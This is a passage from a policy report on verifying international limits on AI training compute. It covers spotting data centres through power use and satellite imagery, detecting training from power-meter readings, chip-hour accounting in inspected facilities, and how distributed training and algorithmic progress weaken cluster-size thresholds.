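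Epoch AI's survey suggests a similar but slower change. The record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt at the record sites grows about 1.4 times a year, which would reduce the 6 MW to about 2 MW after three years. The largest sites are therefore getting easier to detect, because companies are adding computing capacity faster than efficiency is improving, but a cluster with a fixed amount of compute is getting harder to detect.

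Smaller sites also look more like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten traced how this happens at three sizes:

- A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. This is unusual, because only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.
- At 1,000, the site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
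- At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with cooling units that look like ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed four sites between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. This was a single test using public information, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that a government that deliberately tried might hide 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

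The number of candidate sites grows as their size falls. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. Both ranges probably miss some Chinese and company-owned sites. A load of 0.1 MW is also ordinary for mid-sized businesses, of which there are millions.

### Power as a reason to inspect

Scher and colleagues propose that governments monitor power use as one way to locate existing chips. Power use is a weak signal at 6 MW but a much stronger one at 200 MW. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs transmission lines that are visible from space. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants have such lines too, so inspectors would visit sites where nobody can explain the building's purpose. Aaron Scher has also argued for following chips, which is compatible with this proposal.

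The numbers above suggest this would be practical for data centres above 10 MW. Inspectors could visit all 335 to 1,325 of them within a year or two, so a false alarm would waste only one trip. They could not visit 30,000 smaller ones in that time, let alone every business with a similar electricity bill. For those, they would first need another clue, such as chips missing from a register.

Many of the suspicious loads would have innocent explanations. Smelters and other plants that run day and night also have flat demand, as do telephone exchanges and large cold stores. A smelter is easy to tell from a data centre in a photograph, but a cryptocurrency mine is not, because it also consists of thousands of hot processors that run around the clock. A search for AI data centres by electricity use alone would also find many mines. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the US Energy Information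 Administration identified 137 mines in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW and individual sites of up to 500 MW. That combined capacity is about half the total for the 96 sites in Epoch AI's survey.

The count of mines also shows that a government agency can identify large computing loads across a country. It is weaker evidence that an agency could find secret sites, because lawful mines mostly have no reason to hide from a statistics office.

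An inspector who can open a rack should be able to tell a cryptocurrency mine from an AI data centre within minutes. Ordinary data centres are harder to inspect for political reasons. They outnumber AI data centres, and some run classified government networks. Scher and Thiergart doubt that countries would let foreign inspectors into these, and see this as another reason to track chips. An authority that had to skip such sites would miss the buildings where a government could most easily hide a cluster.

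Sites that generate their own electricity may hardly appear in the utility's records. xAI's Colossus ran partly on gas turbines, so its grid connection would have understated its demand. For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's notes quoted by 404 Media. An investigator who checked only Tennessee's permits and utility records would have missed them. However, turbines are easy to spot from above, and in the United States they need their own air-quality permits. Epoch AI expects almost every large site to connect to the grid eventually.

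Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to a training run spread over several sites, though not easily. They note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. Civilian utility records would do little to help investigators find such a programme, so they would have to depend on intelligence or whistleblowers.

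### Can a power meter recognise training?

An electricity bill cannot separate training from inference, but a meter that takes several readings a second might be able to.

In a large training run, all the chips work in step. They calculate for most of a second, then pause to exchange results, which reduces their power use by about 30%. Because thousands of chips do this at the same time, the whole building's demand dips and recovers roughly once a second. In inference, requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of requests changes at every step, so the fluctuations in the chips' power use mostly average out.

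Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested the idea on real hardware. They measured a single H200's power draw ten million times a second while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. This is strong evidence that these kinds of work draw power differently, but an authority would struggle to put a probe like this on every chip in a data centre.

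*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines the more practical case of one meter for the whole site. The pulse is harder to find there because smaller jobs run in the background and the rhythm of a real training run drifts. For example, a single slow chip delays all the others, and temperature changes the speed of the run over a day. Their method tracks the pulse as it drifts, using a technique from sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

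In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. They therefore also tested a rule that combines evidence from many periods before raising an alarm. This rule wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent sites in a day.

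The meter could be simple. It has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. A utility meter that records a total every 15 minutes would therefore be useless for this, however accurate it was.

All of these site-wide results come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half of their model on published measurements, but they had to construct the inference half and have not checked it against real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the method will raise more false alarms at innocent sites. They plan to test it on real groups of chips. Until someone does, the 96% figure supports building a trial system, but it is too uncertain to write into a treaty.

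The rhythm this method detects is also not unique to training. Some large batches of inference have a similar cycle, as do the chips' own power controls and some programs unrelated to AI. An authority could list the known sources of such signals at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. An operator can escape some detections by deliberately disrupting the rhythm, but most such runs in the simulations still set off an alarm within a day, and the disguise made training much less efficient.

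A detected pulse doesn't show how large the training run is either. Training that the draft treaty permits could also set off the alarm, so inspectors would have to find out which job caused it.

The meter also has to be at the site and protected from tampering by the operator, so someone must already have found the data centre and gained access to it. It could help inspectors monitor declared facilities between visits, but they would still depend on utility records, images and tips to find undeclared ones.

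## What do centralised, inspected facilities add, and at what cost?

Consolidation would make access for inspectors and their power meters a condition of owning more than a few AI chips.

### The draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It covers every cluster with more computing capacity or more chip memory than 16 H100s. Each country would have 120 days to put these clusters into facilities declared to a new international body. That body would also receive the country's chip register and approve any transfers.

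Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers can exchange more than 25 gigabits of data per second, or if they work together on one job. Owners therefore could not get under the limit of 16 by splitting a cluster between two buildings with a fast connection. The limit is a compromise, since a lower one would reduce how much a small cluster could train, but smaller clusters are harder for inspectors to find.

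Companies would still own their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where they are, with added monitoring. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them over the internet, as cloud customers do. The draft has no fixed rule for sizes in between, so the company in Ohio could probably keep its 5,000 chips in its own building if inspectors were satisfied with the security there. Governments could also buy chips from owners who would rather sell, and the US government could force a sale under eminent domain if it paid compensation.

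Inspectors must be able to reach every site easily, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport. If a country declared too many sites to monitor, the international body could order it to merge some. Countries would also try to keep AI chips apart from ordinary computers, because mixed facilities are harder to check. Scher and colleagues concede that this separation might not be worth the trouble.

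The United States and China would run the scheme together, and major decisions would need the consent of both. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The cap on further training of existing models would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP.

### Looser versions

Governments could monitor only large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer-reviewed, considers rules for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. It suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. Inspectors would then have few sites to visit, and nobody would have to move any chips. But the Ohio company would escape inspection under the higher threshold, even though it could break the draft agreement's training limit within days. Monitoring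 only the largest sites therefore works much better for rules about the most powerful models than for a low limit on all training.

Another option is a joint international laboratory, in which countries pool chips, money and staff. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that countries could already verify agreements to pool resources, because members of a shared institution can usually see what it does. One of their precedents is the European Coal and Steel Community, which dealt with industries central to its members' security. However, members would learn only about the pooled chips, so a country's secret project at home would be no easier to detect unless the agreement included some other check.

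### What inspectors can do on site

The simplest benefit of centralised, inspected facilities is that inspectors can keep an accurate count of the chips without recounting them all. They can count the chips once, seal the racks and point cameras at the exits, then recount only the racks where a seal has broken or a camera has failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does much the same at nuclear sites, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start doing this at data centres immediately, since it needs no new technology.

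Cameras also make it harder for an owner to borrow back a sold chip for an inspection, because the chip would have to pass the camera twice.

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they know the most work it could have done. This is the starting point for chip-use verification.

### Accounting for chip-hours

One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour. Under the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator logs what its chips do and inspectors check the log. The operator then has to show that too few hours remain for a forbidden training run:

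unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours explained

Here is how the account might look for the Ohio company over 30 days:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (5,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days) | 3,600,000 |
| Running existing models for customers | 2,700,000 |
| Approved training | 300,000 |
| Chips idle, broken or under maintenance | 420,000 |
| Unexplained | 180,000 |

An H100 running at half its peak 16-bit speed would take about 562,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The unexplained hours cover less than a third of that, so inspectors can rule out a complete run of this size during the month. They can't rule out two smaller offences. Further training of an existing model becomes illegal at 10²³ FLOP, which takes only 56,000 chip-hours, and an unapproved run of 10²² FLOP takes about 5,600, or less than 0.2% of the month's total.

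A company can also save a half-trained model and resume training later. If 180,000 hours went unexplained every month, the company could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP during the fourth month. Inspectors would therefore have to keep a running total of unexplained hours from month to month.

Larger sites need more exact accounts of chip use, because a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of the total. A facility with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours a month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use less than 0.8% of them. Gathering chips into very large facilities therefore makes accounting harder, unless inspectors divide the building into sections and keep separate accounts for each.

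Scher and Thiergart describe making such sections by giving each group of 128 chips fast internal connections and a very slow connection to everything else. The groups could still run finished language models for customers, which requires sending out little more than text, but they could not efficiently train one model together, because that requires exchanging large amounts of data. Inspectors would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart expect the design to need only minor changes to existing equipment.

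Each group could still train models on its own. At half speed, 128 H100s would take about six months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to perform 10²³. Inspectors would have to make the groups smaller or check the work inside each one.

### Checking whether the log is true

An operator hiding a training run would give a false explanation for the hours. It could claim that serving customers took 2.7 million chip-hours when 2.2 million would have been enough, and use the other 500,000 for training.

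*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists three signs of this that sensors might detect: the declared work seems slower than it should be, the chips use more power than that work needs, or the detailed pattern of their power use doesn't match that work. Inspectors would need to know how fast each job should run on that equipment, and researchers still have to develop reliable ways to estimate this.

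Inspectors can also repeat a sample of the work. Suppose the company declares an approved training run and saves the model at 1,000 points along the way. Inspectors choose 30 of the intervals between saves at random. For each, they load the saved model, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the next saved model. This takes about 3% of the run's original compute. The inspectors would have a 96% chance of picking at least one invented interval if the company had invented a tenth of them, but only a 26% chance if it had invented one in a hundred. They could check inference similarly, by repeating some of the customers' requests and comparing the answers.

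The results need only match approximately, because AI chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation, and this gives an operator some room to cheat. An operator might also be able to construct saved models that pass the test without having done the declared training. Inspectors would need further tests of the code and data to catch this, and researchers are still developing those tests.

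Inspectors need the company's model, code and data to repeat the work, and these are probably its most valuable secrets. The RAND paper therefore proposes a small "trusted cluster" that both sides protect. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the room around them, including every cable and everyone who leaves, and may shield the room against radio signals. Only a very short result, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

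### What works now

The RAND paper groups the available methods into six layers. A complete version of any one layer should be able to detect a violation without the others, so a cheat would have to get past all of them:

- security features in the AI chips, which record and sign what the chips run
- separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with repeating some of the work
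- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Governments could start whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work with little preparation. How well these would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

The chip features, data-copying devices and sensors can probably all be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. The chip features have the most serious problem because each government would have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed or made. Their security record is also discouraging. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If four million H100s had a similar flaw in their hardware, replacing them would cost about $120 billion. Separate devices could be designed purely for security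 and added to existing chips, but each side would want to take some apart to check that they were not being used to spy.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from harsher assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across scattered sites almost as efficiently as in one place, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties have to cover even secret uses of AI by armies and intelligence agencies. They judge that governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require special hardware in data centres and a data centre that all parties have verified. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

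These forecasts are expert judgements about systems that nobody has yet built at full scale. The RAND paper also covers only very large uses of compute, so its optimistic conclusions do not apply to clusters of 16 chips.

Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The draft agreement also has a blunter fallback. If inspectors cannot verify what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors make sure they stay off. This is easy to check but could be very expensive, because if current methods did not satisfy both the United States and China, much of the world's AI hardware might have to stand idle until better ones were ready.

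### Finding the chips first

Scher and colleagues rely mostly on tracking methods to find the chips that belong in declared facilities. They rated each method for clusters of 16, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, once for a government searching its own territory and once for foreign inspectors checking that government's work. In this simplified version of their ratings, "high" means very useful and "some" means somewhat useful but unreliable.

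| Method | Government at home | Foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports from owners | High at all sizes | High at all sizes |
| Sales and supply records | High from 1,000; some below | High at all sizes |
| Site inspections | High from 100; some at 16 | High from 100; some at 16 |
| Storing or buying owners' chips | High at 16 and 100; some at 1,000 | Some at all sizes |
| Satellite and aerial images | High from 10,000; some at 1,000 | High from 10,000; some at 1,000 |
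| Electricity use | Some from 10,000 | High from 10,000 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | High from 100; some at 16 | Some at all sizes |
| Location checks through firmware | Some at 16 and 100 | Some at 16 and 100 |
| Sting operations | High at 16 and 100 | None |
| Monitoring the black market | High at 16 and 100; some at 1,000 | High from 16 to 10,000 |
| Whistleblowers | Some at all sizes | High at all sizes |

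Scher and colleagues based these ratings on judgement and did not measure how often each method succeeds. Some of the ratings look generous. Whistleblowers get the top rating from foreign inspectors' point of view even at 16 chips, but two people could run the two servers that hold those chips, and both might stay silent. Owners' reports also get a high rating, which is odd because the agreement is designed for governments that expect each other to lie. Reports are useful for comparing with other records, but they are weak evidence by themselves.

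Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could be misused soonest. Their schedule is simplified here. Its last column assumes that chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed, and that peak is about twice the 16-bit peak.

| Deadline | Clusters to register | Time the smallest would need for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
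| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in its group could finish a forbidden run, so larger clusters in the same group could finish one before the deadline. For example, the Ohio company's 5,000 chips would have a deadline of day 10 but could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half days.

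The dates are also judgements, and the last one falls after the treaty's 120-day deadline. Most chips are in a small number of large facilities, so registering those first would quickly cover most of the world's AI compute. But day 1 is realistic only if governments have prepared beforehand. Scher and colleagues expect them to already know where clusters above 1,000 are, and to have sites ready for chips that must move. If the existing facilities lacked space and power, construction could take much longer than the search.

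### What inspectors do not see

Iraq's nuclear programme is the standard example of the risk of relying on declared sites. Before 1991, Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. They accounted for that material accurately but learned little about the rest of the programme. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly at undeclared sites and partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

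The same could happen with chips. As the RAND paper argues, a cheat will choose whichever part of the system is least likely to catch them, so a regime is only about as strong as its weakest part. Excellent monitoring of declared facilities would encourage a determined government to train its model somewhere else.

After Iraq, the IAEA's board approved a protocol in 1997 that lets inspectors look for undeclared material in participating countries. The draft agreement has a similar tool, the challenge inspection, which would give a country 24 hours to open a suspected site. During that time, officials from another country could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, which would make it very hard to remove hundreds of servers unnoticed.

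The voting rule weakens challenge inspections because both the United States and China must agree to each one, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. No country would have to accept more than 20 a year, which is very few compared with the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW. The two countries would therefore still depend heavily on spying on each other, as anticipated in the draft.

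### Tracking and consolidation compared

| | Tracking chips in place | Declared facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Chips of any owner that appear in the records | Clusters above the limit that somebody has found |
| Speed | Can begin with existing sales records | Days for the largest sites, up to two years for the smallest |
| Evidence of use | Very little | Some now, probably much more after years of development |
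| Intrusiveness | Owners disclose purchases, addresses and transfers | Inspectors and sensors stay on site, and some owners must move their chips |
| Cost | Probably tens of millions of dollars a year or less for location checks and follow-up visits | No public estimate; includes inspectors, new buildings, moves and idle chips |
| Security | A central list of chips would attract spies | Inspectors work close to models and private data |
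| Shutting chips down | Officials must find each site or persuade a provider to cut access | Officials can cut the power at a known site |

The biggest advantage of centralised facilities is evidence of how the chips are used. An inspector with a chip count, a power meter and the operator's log can at least test the operator's claims. Consolidation also makes violations easier to prove. If unmonitored clusters are banned, 500 chips in an unregistered warehouse are illegal, whereas under a tracking system they may be a clerical mistake.

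Staff costs for the largest sites look manageable and would be small next to the value of the chips. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Doing the same at all of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW would take 670 to 2,650 inspectors. Excluding the many data centres that are not used for AI would reduce that number, but covering nights and weekends would raise it. Delays to lawful work, and chips that have to stay off because nobody can verify them, would probably cost far more than the staff.

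Scher and colleagues want chips in known places partly so that other countries can disable them if a government breaks the agreement. But a government that expels the inspectors would still have a large, working data centre, and other countries would have little time for diplomacy. By the same 8-bit calculation, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days.

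Destroying the chips and closing the factories would solve this, because rebuilding the industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. They hope instead that monitoring and the threat of sanctions, or even military action, would deter governments. They also mention installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or moving important facilities to third countries. Either would give outsiders more control, but a government would have to accept that a rival could turn off its AI industry.

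### Objections

Consolidation would concentrate power. Two governments would have the final say over large training runs everywhere, and other countries would take on obligations without a vote. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would command it. They suggest limiting the authorities' powers and making their work transparent. Their reply is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others would compare the proposed body with today's AI industry, which is concentrated but has several competing companies. Requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, as the RAND paper suggests, would help whether or not superintelligence arrives soon.

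Sovereignty is a weaker objection, because countries have accepted intrusive inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspections under the START I nuclear treaty, and hundreds took place in its first few years. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. But these inspectors mostly examine weapons and nuclear material, while a data centre may hold the private messages and business records of millions of people who have nothing to do with the agreement.

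Military sites are harder to inspect. The draft provides for lighter inspections there, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge other countries might find unfair. Rivals would also trust these sites least. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. An inspector could then visit a military computing centre without passing through a missile base, but the computing might still be secret.

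Inspections could leak secrets even at ordinary companies. Before approving a training run above 10²² FLOP, the international body's staff could examine all of the run's code and training data. The draft requires supervision and access logs, and bans inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. These rules would make it difficult to copy a whole model, but an inspector could still remember a clever training method. A trusted cluster that reports only "pass" or "fail" would protect secrets much better, but nobody has yet built one that both sides accept.

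Finally, a declared facility is an obvious target for thieves, saboteurs and missiles. The RAND paper points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite a similar risk. The largest AI data centres are already visible from space, so declaring them reveals little. The added risk is greater for small clusters that have to move, because they would no longer be scattered and hard to notice. Guards and better locks can protect these chips from thieves, but not fully from other governments, since the agreement is meant to keep the chips within those governments' reach.

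### Hardware that could replace the facilities

Scher and colleagues propose consolidation because current chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring. They do not think it will always be necessary. If chips could reliably report what they were computing, and owners could not tamper with the reports, the chips could stay where they were.

Scher and colleagues base their estimate of how long this might take on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and two co-authors for the think tank CNAS. The report estimated that it would take two to five years to develop good mechanisms against capable governments that would try to cheat but would suffer serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might be ready within months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress since the report, so they still expected it to take two to five more years.

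Getting the mechanisms into use would take longer. The CNAS report estimated that new chips with the mechanisms would take about four years to enter use. Scher and colleagues think engineers could modify existing chips in one to two years, which would put the whole change between late 2028 and late 2032. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design, a tamper-resistant processor attached to an existing AI chip, which they think engineers could develop and test in less than two years. All these estimates assume that somebody pays for the work. The one-to-two-year estimate also assumes that governments are already tracking existing chips, since engineers would need to locate them first.

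## How small a group of chips has to be watched?

Any rule about AI chips needs a cluster size below which owners are exempt. Scher and colleagues based the 16-chip limit in their draft agreement largely on how long a cluster would take to complete a forbidden training run. That limit could become too high because developers are learning to train one model at several sites and need less compute each year to reach the same capability.

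### From chips to training time

The calculation is a single division:

training time = size of the run in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second if it runs at half its peak 8-bit speed, an assumption that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day, 16 chips in about two years, and a single chip in 32 years. Sixteen chips would reach 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes necessary, in about a week.

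With a limit of 16 chips, owners outside the monitored facilities could train small models freely, but a forbidden training run would be impractically slow. With a limit of 100, the same run would take less than four months. A limit of 16 would also affect almost no private individuals, since very few own that many chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to 8.

The limit does less to enforce another of the draft's rules, which caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach that cap in about ten weeks.

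Finding the clusters is the harder part. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000. They think the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips, and their limit is in that range. A hundred H100s fit in 13 servers, too few for satellite images or electricity records to help.

### How several sites can train one model

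In ordinary training, each chip uses its share of the data to calculate how the model's parameters should change, and the chips combine their results several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Cables inside a data centre can carry that much traffic, but home internet connections can't. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

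Distributed training avoids most of this traffic by combining results less often. A widely used method called DiLoCo works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for perhaps 100 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round and sends out the difference.
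4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site starts the next round from the updated model.

With 500 steps in a round, the sites exchange 500 times less data than if they combined results at every step, and the method's developers found only a small loss of quality. The sites can reduce the traffic further by sending only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits. Each site records what it left out and adds it to a later round.

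The main drawback is that the copies of the model diverge during a round, and averaging doesn't fully correct this. Training therefore becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single-site run to produce an equally good model.

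Earlier versions of DiLoCo also made every site wait for the slowest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes the wait by having a central program combine whatever updates the groups of chips have sent. Its developers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips in eight independent groups, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% when all the chips had to stay synchronised.

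Companies therefore have commercial reasons to improve these methods, whatever happens to AI treaties. They need to cope with failures, and they may also want to spread a training run over several sites because no single site has enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, although Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

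### The largest public runs

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train a model together over the internet. Google has linked its own data centres for years. It trained Gemini Ultra across several of them, but it used its own fast network and kept the chips synchronised. Google DeepMind (2026) has since used the decoupled method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

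Community projects have trained larger models over much slower connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that its team believed in March 2026 was the largest of this kind. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a checking program rejected poor contributions.

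The table compares this run with two earlier ones and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in the ordinary way and released in 2023. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The FLOP column uses the standard approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam where random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | MMLU score |
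|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (internet, 2024) | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience (internet, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (internet, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (data centre, 2023) | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's chips, spread across up to 14 sites of eight H100s each, were computing about 82% of the time. These percentages account for time lost to communication but not for any loss of quality from averaging.

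The exam scores suggest that this loss need not be severe. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Llama 2 on MMLU and slightly lower on some other tests. But Lidin and colleagues point out that the models had different training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distributed training. By 2026, Llama 2 was also far behind the best models.

### How far it could scale

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest runs overall. Epoch AI thinks slow connections are unlikely to limit these projects soon, and that their main problem will be finding enough chips.

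Epoch AI compared AI training networks with other networks that pool people's computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins, was once fast enough to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre. From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it doesn't expect them to catch up with the largest companies this decade.

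This is more reassuring for a government that watches the most advanced models than for one enforcing the draft agreement. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that the agreement would allow. At 20-fold growth a year, runs double in size in less than three months. A network on the scale of Folding@home could use twenty times the limit.

The estimate is also of little use for judging what governments could do. A state that owned 100,000 chips wouldn't need to recruit volunteers, and could connect its sites with much faster links than those used by the internet projects. Nobody has published results from a run that combined several thousand chips at each of many distant sites, so the efficiency of such a run is still uncertain.

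### Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each

Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, split across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They suppose that splitting the run adds 30% to its cost, which a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford. With 30% more work, 100,000 H100s would take 15 days instead of 12 to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Extending Epoch AI's figure for eight sites to 20 gives a penalty of about 80%, which would bring the time to 21 days.

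The illustration matters most for rules about very large runs. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, each of the 20 sites could exceed it alone within days, so inspectors would already have reason to watch all of them. Distributed training threatens the draft agreement through clusters of 16 chips or fewer. Eight 16-chip clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in four to five months, even with the efficiency loss Epoch AI reports.

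Scher and colleagues tried to allow for this. The draft's limit on a small cluster's memory makes it harder to hold a large model, and its 25-gigabit speed test is meant to stop owners from linking small clusters. The speed test now looks weak, because Google's four regions used links at most a fifth as fast, and Covenant-72B's participants needed only 0.5 gigabits per second for downloads and 0.11 for uploads. Such a run would still be illegal, because the draft also counts chips that work on one job as one cluster. But inspectors would have to discover that the clusters were working together.

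Splitting a training run across sites weakens sales records less than other tracking methods, because the number of chips stays the same. A register that adds up each owner's chips across all addresses would show 100,000 chips whether they were in one building or twenty. It would be less useful if the sites had different owners, as in the Covenant run. Location checks would still show which country each chip was in, but not which chips were working together.

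Electricity records lose more of their value, because each site would draw about 9 or 10 MW and no single utility would necessarily see the total. A fast power meter inside a site might detect training, since the chips there would still exchange results at every step. Inspectors who track chip-hours would have to add up the unexplained hours across all the sites, because amounts too small to matter at one site could together be enough for a forbidden run.

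Network limits also become harder to set. The 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart proposed work only if their outside connections are too slow for joint training. The Covenant run shows that those connections would have to be much slower than an ordinary office connection, at least for models of that size.

Some newer training methods also consist largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Separate computers can make the attempts with little communication between them. More than 800 computers took part in INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that further trained an existing model this way, and the inference used four times as much compute as the training itself. An inspector who saw only inference at one of those sites could have missed that the site was part of a training run.

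### The same capability from fewer chips

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, as developers find better training methods and better data. If the compute needed falls by the same factor each year, the number of chips needed to finish a run in the same time is:

chips needed = chips needed today ÷ (yearly factor)^(number of years)

Estimates of the yearly factor range from about 3 to about 60. The table applies four values to a run that needs 10,000 H100s today. The last column shows how long until 16 H100s would be enough.

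| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Chips needed after two years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,100 | 5.9 years |
| 6 | 280 | 3.6 years |
| 16 | 39 | 2.3 years |
| 60 | 3 | 1.6 years |

Scher and Thiergart take the factor of 3 from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, as does the draft agreement. The study covers models from 2012 to 2023 and measures improvements only in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. It leaves out later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which have since become much more important.

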